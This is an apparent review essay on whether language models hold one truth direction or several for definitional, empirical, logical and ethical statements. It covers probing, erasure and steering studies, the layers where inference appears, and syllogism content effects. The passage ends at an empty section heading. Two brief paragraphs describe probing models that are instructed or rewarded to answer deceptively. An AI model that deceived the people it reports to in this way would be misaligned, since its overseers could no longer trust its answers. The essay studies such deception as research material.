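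### Erasing one kind at a time

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced the second method, LEACE. They proved that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if true and false statements have the same average activation. LEACE therefore erases truth by making the two averages equal, while changing the activations as little as possible.

LEACE first subtracts the overall average and rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. It then removes the direction that separates the true average from the false one, and finally it undoes the rescaling. If W is the whitening step, W⁺ its reverse, P the projection onto the direction to be removed, and m the overall average, then

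h̃ = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

Ying and colleagues erased one of the five kinds in this way, retrained and tested all the probes on the altered activations, and started again with another kind. The accuracy of probes for the erased kind fell to chance, while probes for every other kind worked about as well as before on statements of their own kind. This is strong evidence that the five sets do not all depend on a single direction, because if they did, erasing one would have erased them all.

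Transfer between the remaining sets became uneven. A probe might still work well on some sets but fail completely on others. Ying and colleagues conclude that some truth directions are common to a few kinds but not all.

The counts of 14 and 22 directions are a poor guide to how many truth signals a model has. As He and colleagues point out, LEACE removes at most one direction for a label with two values, such as "true" and "false". Removing the difference between the averages for true and false statements in each of the ten sets would therefore take at most ten directions. No linear probe could then find truth within any set, though this guarantee covers only the statements used to compute the averages. INLP needs more rounds because a probe's direction usually differs from the difference between the averages, so removing it leaves part of that difference behind.

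### Estimating the overlaps

Ying and colleagues then tried to work out which kinds share which parts of the activation space. They imagined one subspace for every possible group of sets, for instance one that only definitional and logical statements use. Each subspace has a capacity, and a probe can rely on it only up to that capacity. The transfer score from set A to set B, measured as AUROC above chance, is then roughly a sum:

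transfer(A, B) ≈ sum of A's reliance on every subspace that A and B both use

Erasing a third set E removes from the sum every subspace that E uses. A computer searched for capacities that reproduced the measured scores, with a penalty on total capacity. The largest capacities went to subspaces shared by three to six sets, including one shared by ethical, definitional and logical statements.

The paper says that this "mathematically validates" its hypothesis. That is too strong, because the fit assumes that the space divides into overlapping parts. It shows that such a division can reproduce the scores, but other divisions might do so equally well. Ten sets give 1,023 possible subspaces and, counting each probe's reliance on them, about 6,100 unknown numbers, but the experiments supply only about 600 scores. The answer therefore depends heavily on the penalty. The fit also gave little prominence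 to subspaces shared by all the sets or used by only one, although stratified INLP was designed to find these two types of direction and did find them. The researchers added these subspaces to their chart by hand for comparison.

The assumption about erasure is a more serious problem, as an extension of the toy example shows. Suppose true logical statements centre on (1, 0, 0) and false ones on (−1, 0, 0), so that the three kinds share only the first axis. The fit assumes that erasing empirical truth removes this whole axis, because facts use it, so a definitional probe should no longer work on logic. But LEACE removes only the direction (1, 0, 1). True definitions move to (0.5, 1, −0.5), true logical statements move to (0.5, 0, −0.5), and transfer between them is still about 0.97. To explain that score, the fit would have to add a subspace that definitions and logic share without facts,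 although the example contains none.

### Steering along the directions

None of this shows whether the model uses these directions when it answers questions. To test that, Ying and colleagues steered a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as the name of a different person, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

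with and without a push along a truth direction at layer 15. Directions specific to one set raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the shared direction lowered it by 0.07. The odds of the correct answer against the wrong one thus rose by about 5 per cent in the first case and fell by about 7 per cent in the second. These are small changes, and they mostly adjusted the model's confidence instead of reversing its answers. They were largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11.

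Ying and colleagues suggest that a shared direction may be good for monitoring a model but not for steering it. One possible reason is that the shared direction is only a combination of specific directions, and the model uses only those.

However, the test favoured the specific directions. All the questions were about facts, and several of the 14 specific directions came from purely factual datasets. Two of these, one from a dataset of general facts and one from a dataset about chemical elements, were among the most effective. The data behind the shared direction also included answers in which a model went along with a user's mistake. The direction specific to those answers did even more harm than the shared one, so including them may have made the shared direction worse. A fairer comparison would also use questions about definitions and logic, and would build the shared direction without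 any lies.

Later work gives a more general reason to expect weak results. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models, from the best probe, which separates true and false answers as cleanly as possible, to the difference of means. They adjusted the strength of each push so that all disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference of means did.

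Probing and steering call for different directions. A good probe tilts away from unrelated variation, as logistic regression does, while a good steering direction should reproduce the whole average difference between true and false. Stratified INLP takes its directions from probes and requires them to be at right angles to one another, which can move them even further from the difference of means. This may explain why all the effects were small, but it doesn't explain why the shared direction did harm.

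How varied the training statements are may matter too. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested 38 datasets, including the five sets of truths from Ying and colleagues. They found that steering works better when true and false activations are far apart compared with the spread within each group:

signal-to-noise = |μ⁺ − μ⁻|² / (total variance of true + total variance of false)

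On the five truth sets, this ratio correlated with steering success at 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the model. In the original toy example, the ratio is 13.3 for definitions alone but 3.75 when we pool definitions and facts, because pooling shortens the average difference and adds spread. So we would expect a shared direction to steer less well even if the model used it as much as the others, though again this does not explain a harmful effect.

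A probe's direction can also combine features that affect the model's answers with features that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe in a model instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, and ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. Only 22 of the top 200 features appeared on both lists. Removing features on both lists changed the answer for 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features only on the probe-alignment list changed it for 6 per cent, and removing random features changed it for 1 per cent.

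Researchers can steer a model's answers much more strongly with directions chosen to change answers than with directions chosen to predict truth. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements and searched for directions that reversed the answers without disturbing other tasks. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they found a set of five such directions, and every combination they sampled reversed all the answers. But "Yes" was always the right answer to a true statement, so a direction that merely favoured the word "Yes" might also have passed this test, and the directions they found may have little to do with how the model represents truth.

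### One dataset for each kind

The main objection to the evidence for kind-specific directions is that Ying and colleagues have only one dataset for each kind of truth. A direction that works only on their definitional statements could be specific to definitional truth, or to that dataset's topics, sentence patterns and ways of introducing errors.

More analysis of the same data can't settle this. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls this general problem "perfect aliasing": two labels agree on every training example, so nobody can tell from those examples which one a probe has learned. He demonstrates it with a game in which a model sees a secret number, 0 or 1, and earns rewards for reporting it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With allies, the true number and the required answer are always the same. In one model, a probe trained only on conversations with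 allies had an AUROC of 0.006 when tested on conversations with rivals, as if the model had reversed the truth. A probe trained on both types of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true number, but the first probe had tracked the required answer.

Kind and dataset are confounded in the same way. Every definitional statement comes from the definitional dataset, which contains only statements labeled "definitional". The ethical items are the clearest case, because they come from a different source and have their own format. A direction that works only for them might reflect that format rather than ethics.

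Datasets of the same kind can differ enough to cause this problem. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studied a model with 1.5 billion parameters using pairs of true and false sentences. A single direction fitted to one collection of facts had an AUROC of 0.79. When Vicidomini mixed in statements from a second collection, the best single direction scored only 0.64. A probe that could use all the numbers scored 0.84 on the mixture and 0.85 on the first collection, so truth was about as readable as before but no longer lay along one main direction.

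The word "not" has an even larger effect. In the same model, a direction fitted to ordinary statements of fact scored 0.98 on other ordinary statements and 0.08 on negated ones. Both sets of sentences are empirical and concern the same facts, but if someone had labelled them as two kinds of truth, they would have looked far more separate than definitions and facts do. Similarly, the "specific" steering directions built from factual datasets include one for chemical elements and one for general facts. These can't both be specific to empirical truth, so at least in these cases "specific" means specific to a dataset.

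The objection doesn't affect the evidence for a shared direction, because a probe that works on all the sets has to rely on something they have in common, however else they differ.

### An experiment that would decide it

To separate kind from dataset, researchers would need several datasets for each kind and the same topics in every kind. A small version could use three topics:

| Topic | Definitional | Empirical | Logical |
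|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | A fledgling is a young bird. | Emperor penguins breed in Antarctica. | If all finches are birds and no bird is a fish, then no finch is a fish. |
| Medicine | An analgesic is a drug that relieves pain. | Aspirin lowers fever. | If all painkillers are drugs and aspirin is a painkiller, then aspirin is a drug. |
| Geography | An isthmus is a narrow strip of land joining two larger areas. | Panama is in Central America. | If all capitals are cities and Lima is a capital, then Lima is a city. |

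Each of the nine cells would contain hundreds of statements, ideally from more than one source, such as a dictionary, a database and a group of human writers. The word "not" should be equally common in true and false statements. Some logical items should use invented names, so that the model can't evaluate the conclusion as a factual claim.

Part of the material already exists. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the sets about cities, medicines and words that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also used. Each set contains correct pairings, such as a medicine with the condition it treats, both in a true sentence and in a false one with "not". It also contains incorrect pairings, made by shuffling the correct ones, again with and without "not". Two of the sets are empirical and one is definitional, and all three are built the same way. However, there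 is no logical set, and each set still has its own topic.

The analysis could follow stratified INLP with one change. After removing the shared directions, researchers would train a definitional probe on definitions about birds and medicine and test it on definitions about geography. If the probe detects something specific to definitional truth, it should work on the geography definitions and fail on facts and logic, but if it has learned features of its training sets, it should fail on all three.

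A second check would repeat the whole procedure with the wrong groups. There are 280 ways to divide nine cells into three groups of three, and only one matches the three kinds of truth. If kind matters, that grouping should produce directions that carry over to new sets better than those from nearly all the others. The most interesting alternative is grouping by topic. If it produced "bird truth" and "medicine truth" directions that were just as distinct, the evidence for definitional, empirical and logical directions would mean very little.

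For every transfer test, the researchers should also report a wording-only baseline, like those in *How High Is 0.6?*. They should repeat the analysis at many layers, because *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that truth directions change greatly from layer to layer. No one appears to have published an experiment of this kind.

### Do definitions group with facts or with logic?

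For now, the best evidence on how the kinds group is that some share directions that others don't. Ying and colleagues removed what all ten sets had in common, then what the four non-ethical kinds had in common, and still found directions that worked for definitional, empirical and fictional statements together. Logical statements were not in this group. The direction shared by all ten sets also did worst on logic, with 85 per cent accuracy.

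This fits the prediction that definitions group with facts, because a model can store both, and that logic is separate. A model could store statements such as "Peter Pan can fly" in the same way.

But directions that depend on sentence style could explain the grouping equally well and more simply. The definitional, empirical and fictional sets consist mostly of short sentences about a named person or thing, while the logical set includes formulas and "if" sentences. The researchers also don't report an obvious check, which is whether directions shared by definitions and logic alone are weaker when found with the same number of rounds.

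The estimate of overlapping subspaces suggests the opposite, since one of its larger subspaces is shared by definitional, logical and ethical statements but not by empirical ones. This would fit Frege's view that definitional truths are disguised logical truths, though it would be odd for ethical verdicts to belong with them. The erasure assumption can produce spurious overlaps, so this result deserves less weight than the directions found by INLP.

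Erasure tests Frege's view more directly. If he is right, erasing definitional truth should damage probes for logic more than probes for facts. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, probes retrained on logical or on empirical statements after the erasure worked almost as well as before. This is only weak evidence against Frege's grouping, because LEACE had removed a single direction and the probes could use whatever remained. On balance, the results slightly favour grouping definitions with facts.

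## Is logical truth worked out later than remembered fact?

Many of the statements used to test logic in these experiments may not require inference. Ying and colleagues include "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" and the rule for forming a contrapositive. Both are textbook laws, so a model could recognise them as it recognises "Paris is the capital of France". Remembering a law is different from applying it, as Quine showed in his argument about logical conventions.

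A better test uses statements whose truth a model could not have stored. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) give models short problems. For example, A is true, B is false, and C means "not A or not B", so C is true. If B were true, C would be false. The facts change from one problem to the next, so a model has to use the ones in the prompt.

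Inference of this kind should take more steps than recall. Because a model's layers run in sequence, a probe might first detect the truth of an inferred statement at a later layer than the truth of a remembered one. Testing this requires probing more than one layer, but Ying and colleagues ran their main comparison at a single layer, layer 33 of 80.

### From one city to six

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes at every layer using nine sets of statements. The sets range from a single fact about a city to counting over six cities, and from one arithmetic operation to three. The city examples here are simplified.

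| Task | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| One city | Paris is in France. |
| One city with "not" | Paris is not in Peru. |
| Two cities joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Lima is in Peru. |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Italy: Rome, Milan. |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Italy: Rome, Lima, Oslo, Milan, Cairo. |
| Counting over six cities, two countries | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Italy and 1 in Peru: Rome, Lima, Oslo, Milan, Cairo, Delhi. |
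| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Each set has between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true. False sums are off by at most 10, so they aren't obviously wrong. The researchers tested four chat models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results come from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers.

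The truth of simple facts became readable in the early to middle layers, and the truth of sums much later. At layer 12, a probe trained and tested on one-operation sums had an AUROC of only about 0.65, and the scores for arithmetic kept rising through the late layers.

The early scores for facts are somewhat misleading, though, because probes in the early layers also responded to whether a sentence contained "not", as we would expect if truth and negation share two dimensions of the activations. Truth separated from negation only in the middle layers. A representation of factual truth that works with and without "not" therefore appears after the first good probe scores, but still before the truth of sums.

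These results allow a rough check of whether the logical statements in the five-kind dataset involve inference. Ying and colleagues' probe for logical statements scored above 0.95 at layer 33 of 80, about two-fifths of the way through the model. At a similar depth in the smaller Llama, around layer 13, sums were barely readable. The logical statements therefore behaved more like remembered facts than like calculations. This is only suggestive, because a 70-billion-parameter model may need a smaller share of its layers to do a sum.

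A probe trained on single cities worked well on statements with "not" and on pairs joined by "and", but not on the harder task of counting over five or six cities. Training on counting over two cities didn't help either. That probe scored 0.57 on counting over five, while a probe trained on the five-city statements themselves scored 0.82. The model therefore had some information about which of the five-city statements were true, but the two-city probe's direction didn't capture it.

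To find where scores start to drop, the researchers also tried lists of three and four cities. Probes trained and tested on lists of the same length scored almost perfectly with two cities. Their scores dropped with three and hardly fell further with four or five. Scores on arithmetic declined similarly. A probe trained on one operation did much worse on two and worse still on three, and a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

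All the counting statements are empirical, since their truth depends on where cities are. The worst failures of transfer in this study therefore occur within one kind of truth.

### What "and" and "or" require

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested logical connectives more directly. They trained probes on simple statements about six topics, such as animals and chemical elements, and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, at one layer in the first half of the model, the probes transferred to both kinds of pair, but did better with "and" than with "or" on three of the topics.

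Bao and colleagues take the task to require several hidden steps, in which the model judges both parts, interprets the connective and works out the truth of the whole. But a probe could get a perfect score without the last two steps, simply by adding up how true the parts are:

| Parts that are true | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | True | True |
| One | False | True |
| Neither | False | False |

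Suppose the probe scores a compound by how many of its two parts are true. True "and" statements then score 2, and false ones score 1 or 0. True "or" statements score 2 or 1, and false ones score 0. The AUROC is 1.0 within each type, even though the score doesn't depend on the connective.

Researchers could rule this out by using only compounds with exactly one true part, some joined by "and" and others by "or". "Paris is in France or Lima is in Japan" is true, and the same sentence with "and" is false, but a probe that adds up the parts would give both the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. Adding up the parts doesn't explain why the probes did worse with "or", so the connective must matter somehow. Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" is harder for the model to interpret.

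The same idea could explain why counting becomes difficult at three cities. With two cities, "Exactly 2 of these cities are in Italy" is true only when both are, so the true statements are the ones with the most matches. With three cities, the statement is false when one is in Italy, true when two are, and false when all three are, so ranking statements by their number of matches puts some false ones above true ones. The model has to compare the total with the number in the sentence, which is a small but real step of inference.

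For their other main result, Bao and colleagues trained probes on ordinary statements in eight Llama models and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. The probes failed on all six topics in the two weakest models and worked on all six in the most capable, a chat model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, but the trend suggests that some probes fail to transfer because the model is weak, not because there is a boundary between kinds of truth.

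### Asking the model to check

In the experiments on cities and sums, the model at first received each statement without a question. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi then put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They also tried other wordings, such as asking whether the statement was true or false.

This made arithmetic probes work better on facts about cities. The table gives their average AUROC on the three simplest city tasks, at layer 25 of the main model.

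| Probe trained on | Statement alone | With a question about correctness |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Two operations | Weak transfer | 0.96 |

A direction learned only from arithmetic could rank statements about cities perfectly. The results of checking a sum and recalling a fact about a city can lie along the same direction, however the model produces them.

However, this direction may represent the answer the model is about to give rather than truth itself. After "Answer:", the model's next word is likely to be "Yes" or "True" for any correct statement, whatever the subject. A probe trained on sums could learn to detect that the model is about to produce such a word, and then detect the same thing in statements about cities.

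The control experiments give this explanation some support. When the researchers kept the question but left out "Answer:", the directions were much like those for statements alone. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with the meaningless words "Green table running bright", transfer didn't improve either. The improvement seems to require both a question about correctness and a place to answer it. To separate truth from the answer the model is about to give, researchers could ask "Is the following incorrect?", so that the model should say "No" to true statements.

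Adding the question also changed the probe direction for each task. For simple facts, the directions found with and without the question were almost at right angles. Ordinary cosine similarity can mislead, but the transfer scores changed too. Probes trained on city statements without the question did much worse at some layers when tested with it, while the scores of probes for sums fell less.

Asking for a check did not make probes trained on simple facts work on harder tasks such as counting over longer lists. The benefit of asking also depended on the model. In the Llama models, it appeared when probes trained on arithmetic were tested on simple facts, but in the Gemma models it was greater when probes trained on counting were tested on simple facts.

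### A separate route or just more steps?

Two things could explain why the truth of sums appears late. Models may have separate mechanisms for recall and inference, or they may need more layers for anything difficult, whether fact or inference.

The arithmetic results don't show which explanation is right, because the sums are also harder than the facts. Even the set with one operation includes multiplication, so the model may have to tell whether 47 × 83 is 3,901 or 3,894. Researchers could check this by scoring very easy sums, such as 2 + 3 = 5, separately. If the truth of these sums became readable as early as the location of Paris, the delay would be due to difficulty. But the model might have memorised the easy sums, so researchers would also need to test easy inferences with new content, like those about A, B and C.

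Arithmetic may not be a good substitute for logic. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the parts of a model that support memorisation. They estimated how sensitive the model's predictions were to a change in each direction of its weights, the adjustable numbers that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Averaged over a large sample of text, this sensitivity is higher for directions that many different texts rely on than for those that help with only a few memorised passages. The researchers removed the less sensitive directions from the MLPs of three layers in a model with 7 billion parameters and measured how much of its original accuracy was left.

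| Task | Accuracy kept (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99 |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16 |

The edit harmed mathematics about as much as factual recall, or more, but barely affected logic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that precise calculation may need specialised directions that few other tasks use. If either explanation is right, we can infer little about when logical truth appears from the late appearance of arithmetic truth.

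The experiment is also the best evidence here that recall and inference use different mechanisms, because removing the same weights damaged recall but spared inference. The percentages may exaggerate the contrast, however. At least one of the logic tests had only two possible answers, and a model that gets 70 per cent of true-or-false questions right would keep 71 per cent of its accuracy if it only guessed. The models could also write out their reasoning on some of these tasks, so the results don't show that judging logical truth without written reasoning uses a separate mechanism.

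Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, make a similar claim on much weaker evidence. They report that disabling "recall" components lowered recall by 15 per cent and reasoning by 2, with roughly the opposite result for "reasoning" components. But they had only 30 prompts of each type, so a drop of 15 per cent amounts to four or five questions. One reasoning prompt asks which continent Paris is in and gives the countries and continents needed to work it out, but a model could answer from memory. They also say that reasoning happens in deeper layers, but in their tests only layers 1, 2 and 18 of 28 consistently favoured reasoning.

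Other results suggest that recall and inference differ by degree. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had GPT-4o rate exam questions from 0, for pure memory, to 1, for pure reasoning. They then found a direction in each tested model's activations by subtracting the mean for memory questions from the mean for reasoning questions. In one 8-billion-parameter model, a question's position along this direction correlated at 0.84 with its rating. Programming tasks, which need both memory and reasoning, lay near the middle.

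This direction distinguishes types of question, not true statements from false ones. It shows that a model can represent how much reasoning a question needs, but ratings for reasoning may partly measure difficulty.

### Do models reason one layer at a time?

The layers seem to have different functions in Chen and colleagues' problems about A, B and C. The researchers replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with an average and measured how much this harmed the answer. Replacing the stated facts did the most harm in the early layers, replacing the logical expression in the middle layers, and replacing the final question in the late layers. The order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts. The late effect of the question is unsurprising, because the model has to produce its answer there.

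Difficulty also mattered within these logical problems. Chen and colleagues changed a fact in the prompt, then restored the original activations for the stated facts and measured how far the answer moved back. Restoring them in the late layers had more effect on harder problems, with an average correlation of 0.45 between difficulty and the size of the effect. So models keep using the premises into later layers when an inference is hard. All the problems were logical, so a separate route for logic can't explain the difference.

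*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also found that in models with more layers, probes could more easily read from the activations whether intermediate steps of a deduction were provable. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in a small Gemma model, the signal for truthfulness is strongest in the middle layers, while the signal for reasoning weakens between layers 6 and 14 and recovers at layer 15. The second signal identifies reasoning in general, so its recovery doesn't show that the model has determined whether an inference is valid by that layer.

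However, the order of the layers need not match the order of the steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions that require a chain of facts, such as going from a book to its author, then to the author's country, and then to that country's capital. If a model worked through the chain layer by layer, the author should become readable first and the capital last.

When a Llama model correctly answered questions that chained three facts, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.6 on average, while the two intermediate items became readable only at layers 17.8 and 15.3. Perhaps the model sometimes guesses the answer from a direct association and activates the intermediate items later. Whatever the reason, the layer at which an item becomes readable doesn't prove whether the model inferred it or remembered it.

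Overall, difficulty explains more of the layer-by-layer evidence than the kind of truth does. Transfer breaks down even among empirical statements once they require counting, and the premises of logical problems matter for longer when the problems are harder. Merullo and colleagues' results still make it plausible that recall and inference use different weights, but that doesn't have to mean they happen at different times.

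### Small models without written working

These limits may be due more to the models than to the nature of truth. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the experiments on cities and sums, got only 64 per cent of Chen and colleagues' logical problems right when the facts came first, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, got 87 per cent. If a model can't work out whether a statement is true, a probe can't be expected to find the answer in its activations.

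Small models can fail at very short inferences. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested questions in which a model had to follow one link and then retrieve a birth year from the text. Most models scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Only those with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50 per cent, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. These models had trained on a trillion tokens, so the result applies to models of their size with that much training.

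Poulis, Crovella and Terzi leave open whether their findings hold for larger models or for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The break at three cities may therefore not be a general limit on truth probes. Statements also get longer as the tasks get harder, which could explain part of the decline.

Written reasoning also lets a model split a calculation into steps. To check (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13, it can write that 37 + 15 is 52, that 12 − 8 is 4, and then that 52 / 4 is 13. Each line needs only one operation, and later tokens can refer back to it, so the model doesn't have to fit the whole calculation into one pass through its layers. A probe that fails on the original statement might still work on each line, but researchers would have to train and test it on the model's own written steps, where the activations may not mark a mistake as false.

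## Do models confuse what follows with what is true?

Someone who checks an argument can ask whether it is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises, and whether the conclusion is true. Validity is a matter of logic: joining the premises and conclusion of a valid argument into a single "if" sentence gives a logical truth. A conclusion is plausible, as researchers use the word here, if it agrees with how the world actually is. All four combinations are possible:

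| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All flowers need water. Roses are flowers. Therefore roses need water. | All things with fins live in the desert. Dolphins have fins. Therefore dolphins live in the desert. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All flowers need water. Dolphins need water. Therefore dolphins are flowers. |

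*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) uses the arguments about the desert and about roses being flowers as examples. The two invalid arguments make the same mistake. Needing water doesn't make something a flower, even though roses are flowers. The argument about the desert must have a false premise, because a valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion.

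People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they believe, and language models do too. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave newly written problems to people and to several models of the time, including GPT-3.5. Content had little effect on accuracy in the easiest task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". On syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion, like those in the table), people and all the models did better when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. Their main error was to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Researchers call this influence of subject matter on logical judgements the content effect.

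### Measuring the content effect

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2026), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, searched models' activations for the cause of the content effect. The premises of a syllogism can take 64 forms, of which 27 allow a valid conclusion. They combined each of the 64 forms with ten sets of three words, such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines", to make 640 syllogisms with plausible conclusions and 640 with implausible ones.

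They tested ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, a model was given an argument and had to answer "valid" or "invalid". In the other, it was given only a conclusion, such as "All evergreens are pines", and had to answer "true" or "false". The table gives Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on the first task, in per cent.

| Argument | Answering at once | After written reasoning |
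|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.00 | 98.67 |
| Valid, implausible | 60.92 | 93.10 |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.50 | 86.64 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.04 | 100.00 |

The content-effect score is the average gain in accuracy when plausibility favours the right answer. For the model answering at once, it is

(100.00 − 60.92 + 98.04 − 67.50) / 2 = 34.8 points, or 0.348.

A score of 0 means that plausibility has no overall influence on the verdicts, and a score of 1 means that it determines them completely. The score also equals the rate at which the model answers "valid" when the conclusion is plausible minus the rate when it is implausible. With valid and invalid arguments weighted equally, Qwen2.5-32B answered "valid" for 66 per cent of the arguments with plausible conclusions and 31 per cent of those with implausible ones.

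The model's answers also depended on whether the argument was valid, not only on whether its conclusion was plausible. When the conclusion was plausible, the model accepted all the valid arguments but only a third of the invalid ones. When the conclusion was implausible, it accepted 61 per cent of the valid arguments and 2 per cent of the invalid ones.

When the model could reason in writing before answering, its score fell to 0.096. All ten models showed a content effect when they answered at once, with scores from 0.063 to 0.418. Written reasoning lowered the score of all but Qwen3-32B, which had started with the lowest score.

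### Two overlapping directions

Bertolazzi and colleagues then recorded the activations at the last token before each answer. They used difference of means to compute a validity direction from the "valid" and "invalid" answers and a plausibility direction from the "true" and "false" ones. They grouped the activations by the model's own answers, even when these were wrong, because they wanted to know how the model represents its own judgments of validity and truth.

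In the late layers, adding or subtracting one of these directions reversed nearly all the answers on its own task. The researchers compared the directions only at layers where this reversed more than three quarters of the answers. In the two models they describe in most detail, the cosine between the validity and plausibility directions was 0.48 to 0.64. As controls, they built directions for whether a request is harmless and for whether one word names a broader category than another. These control directions had average cosines with the validity direction much closer to zero, between −0.17 and 0.13.

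Pushing a model's activations along the plausibility direction could also make it call an invalid argument valid, and pushing them along the validity direction could make it call a false statement true. In every model except the smallest Qwen3, this reversed more than three quarters of the answers at one or more layers.

The researchers also asked whether models with more similar directions are more biased. They tested each model with up to six prompts, three that asked for an immediate answer and three that asked for written reasoning. This gave 57 usable combinations of model and prompt, to which they fitted the equation

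content effect ≈ −0.260 + 0.557 × cosine + 0.188 (if the model answers at once).

A cosine higher by 0.1 is associated with a content effect higher by about 0.06. This estimate is imprecise: the 95% confidence interval for the slope is 0.10 to 1.01. Answering immediately rather than reasoning in writing first makes as much difference to the content effect as raising the cosine by 0.34, which is twice the range observed in the two main models.

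### A general signal for "yes"

The overlap may simply reflect a general signal for "yes" in both directions. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, and the researchers read the activations just before the model gave its answer. The same problem arises in the experiments where a model had to check sums and facts.

A small example shows how much such a signal could explain. Suppose a model's activation just before it answers consists of three numbers. The first is 1 if the model is about to approve and −1 if it is about to reject. The second is 1 or −1 depending on whether the argument seems valid, and is 0 in the other task. The third does the same for plausibility. The validity direction is then (2, 2, 0) and the plausibility direction (2, 0, 2), so their cosine is

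4 / (√8 × √8) = 0.5,

which is within the observed range. If the answer depends only on the first number, adding the plausibility direction to a rejected argument makes the model call it valid. The example reproduces both the overlap and the cross-steering, even though this model represents validity and plausibility separately.

The controls rule out some versions of this explanation. All the tasks require a choice between two words, so if that choice alone caused the overlap, the control directions should have shown it too. The order of the options can't be the main cause either. The prompts list "valid" and "true" before their opposites, but the prompt about categories also lists its positive answer first, and its direction hardly overlaps with validity. However, the controls can't rule out a signal for agreement that "valid" and "true" share, because their own positive answers, "harmless"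 and "hypernym" (a word that names a broader category), don't express agreement.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found evidence of such a signal. They asked a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took the direction along which its activations varied most. They then had the model judge claims about the alphabet, for example that "a" comes before "b". The positions of these claims along the support direction correlated at 0.995 with their positions along a direction found from the alphabet task. The claims fall into two groups, and any direction that separates the groups well will produce a high correlation, so the figure is less remarkable than it sounds. But it is still striking that a direction based on political and moral opinions separates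 them at all.

The signal does not depend on a particular answer word. The model answered "A" or "B" to the opinion statements and "right" or "wrong" to the alphabet claims. Pushing activations along the support direction also changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative, where the answers were "M" and "N". The same push had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

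Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) generalise the objection in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that a direction labelled "correctness" may track which answer the model assigns a higher probability. They trained probes to identify correct answers, some on questions where the model gave the correct answer a higher probability and others on questions where it gave a wrong answer a higher probability. On new questions, the first group beat a baseline that used answer probabilities, while the second did worse than the baseline. They trained other probes only to identify which of two wrong answers the model rated more probable, and on two of the question sets these probes still beat the baseline at picking correct answers.

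### Is the overlap the cause of the bias?

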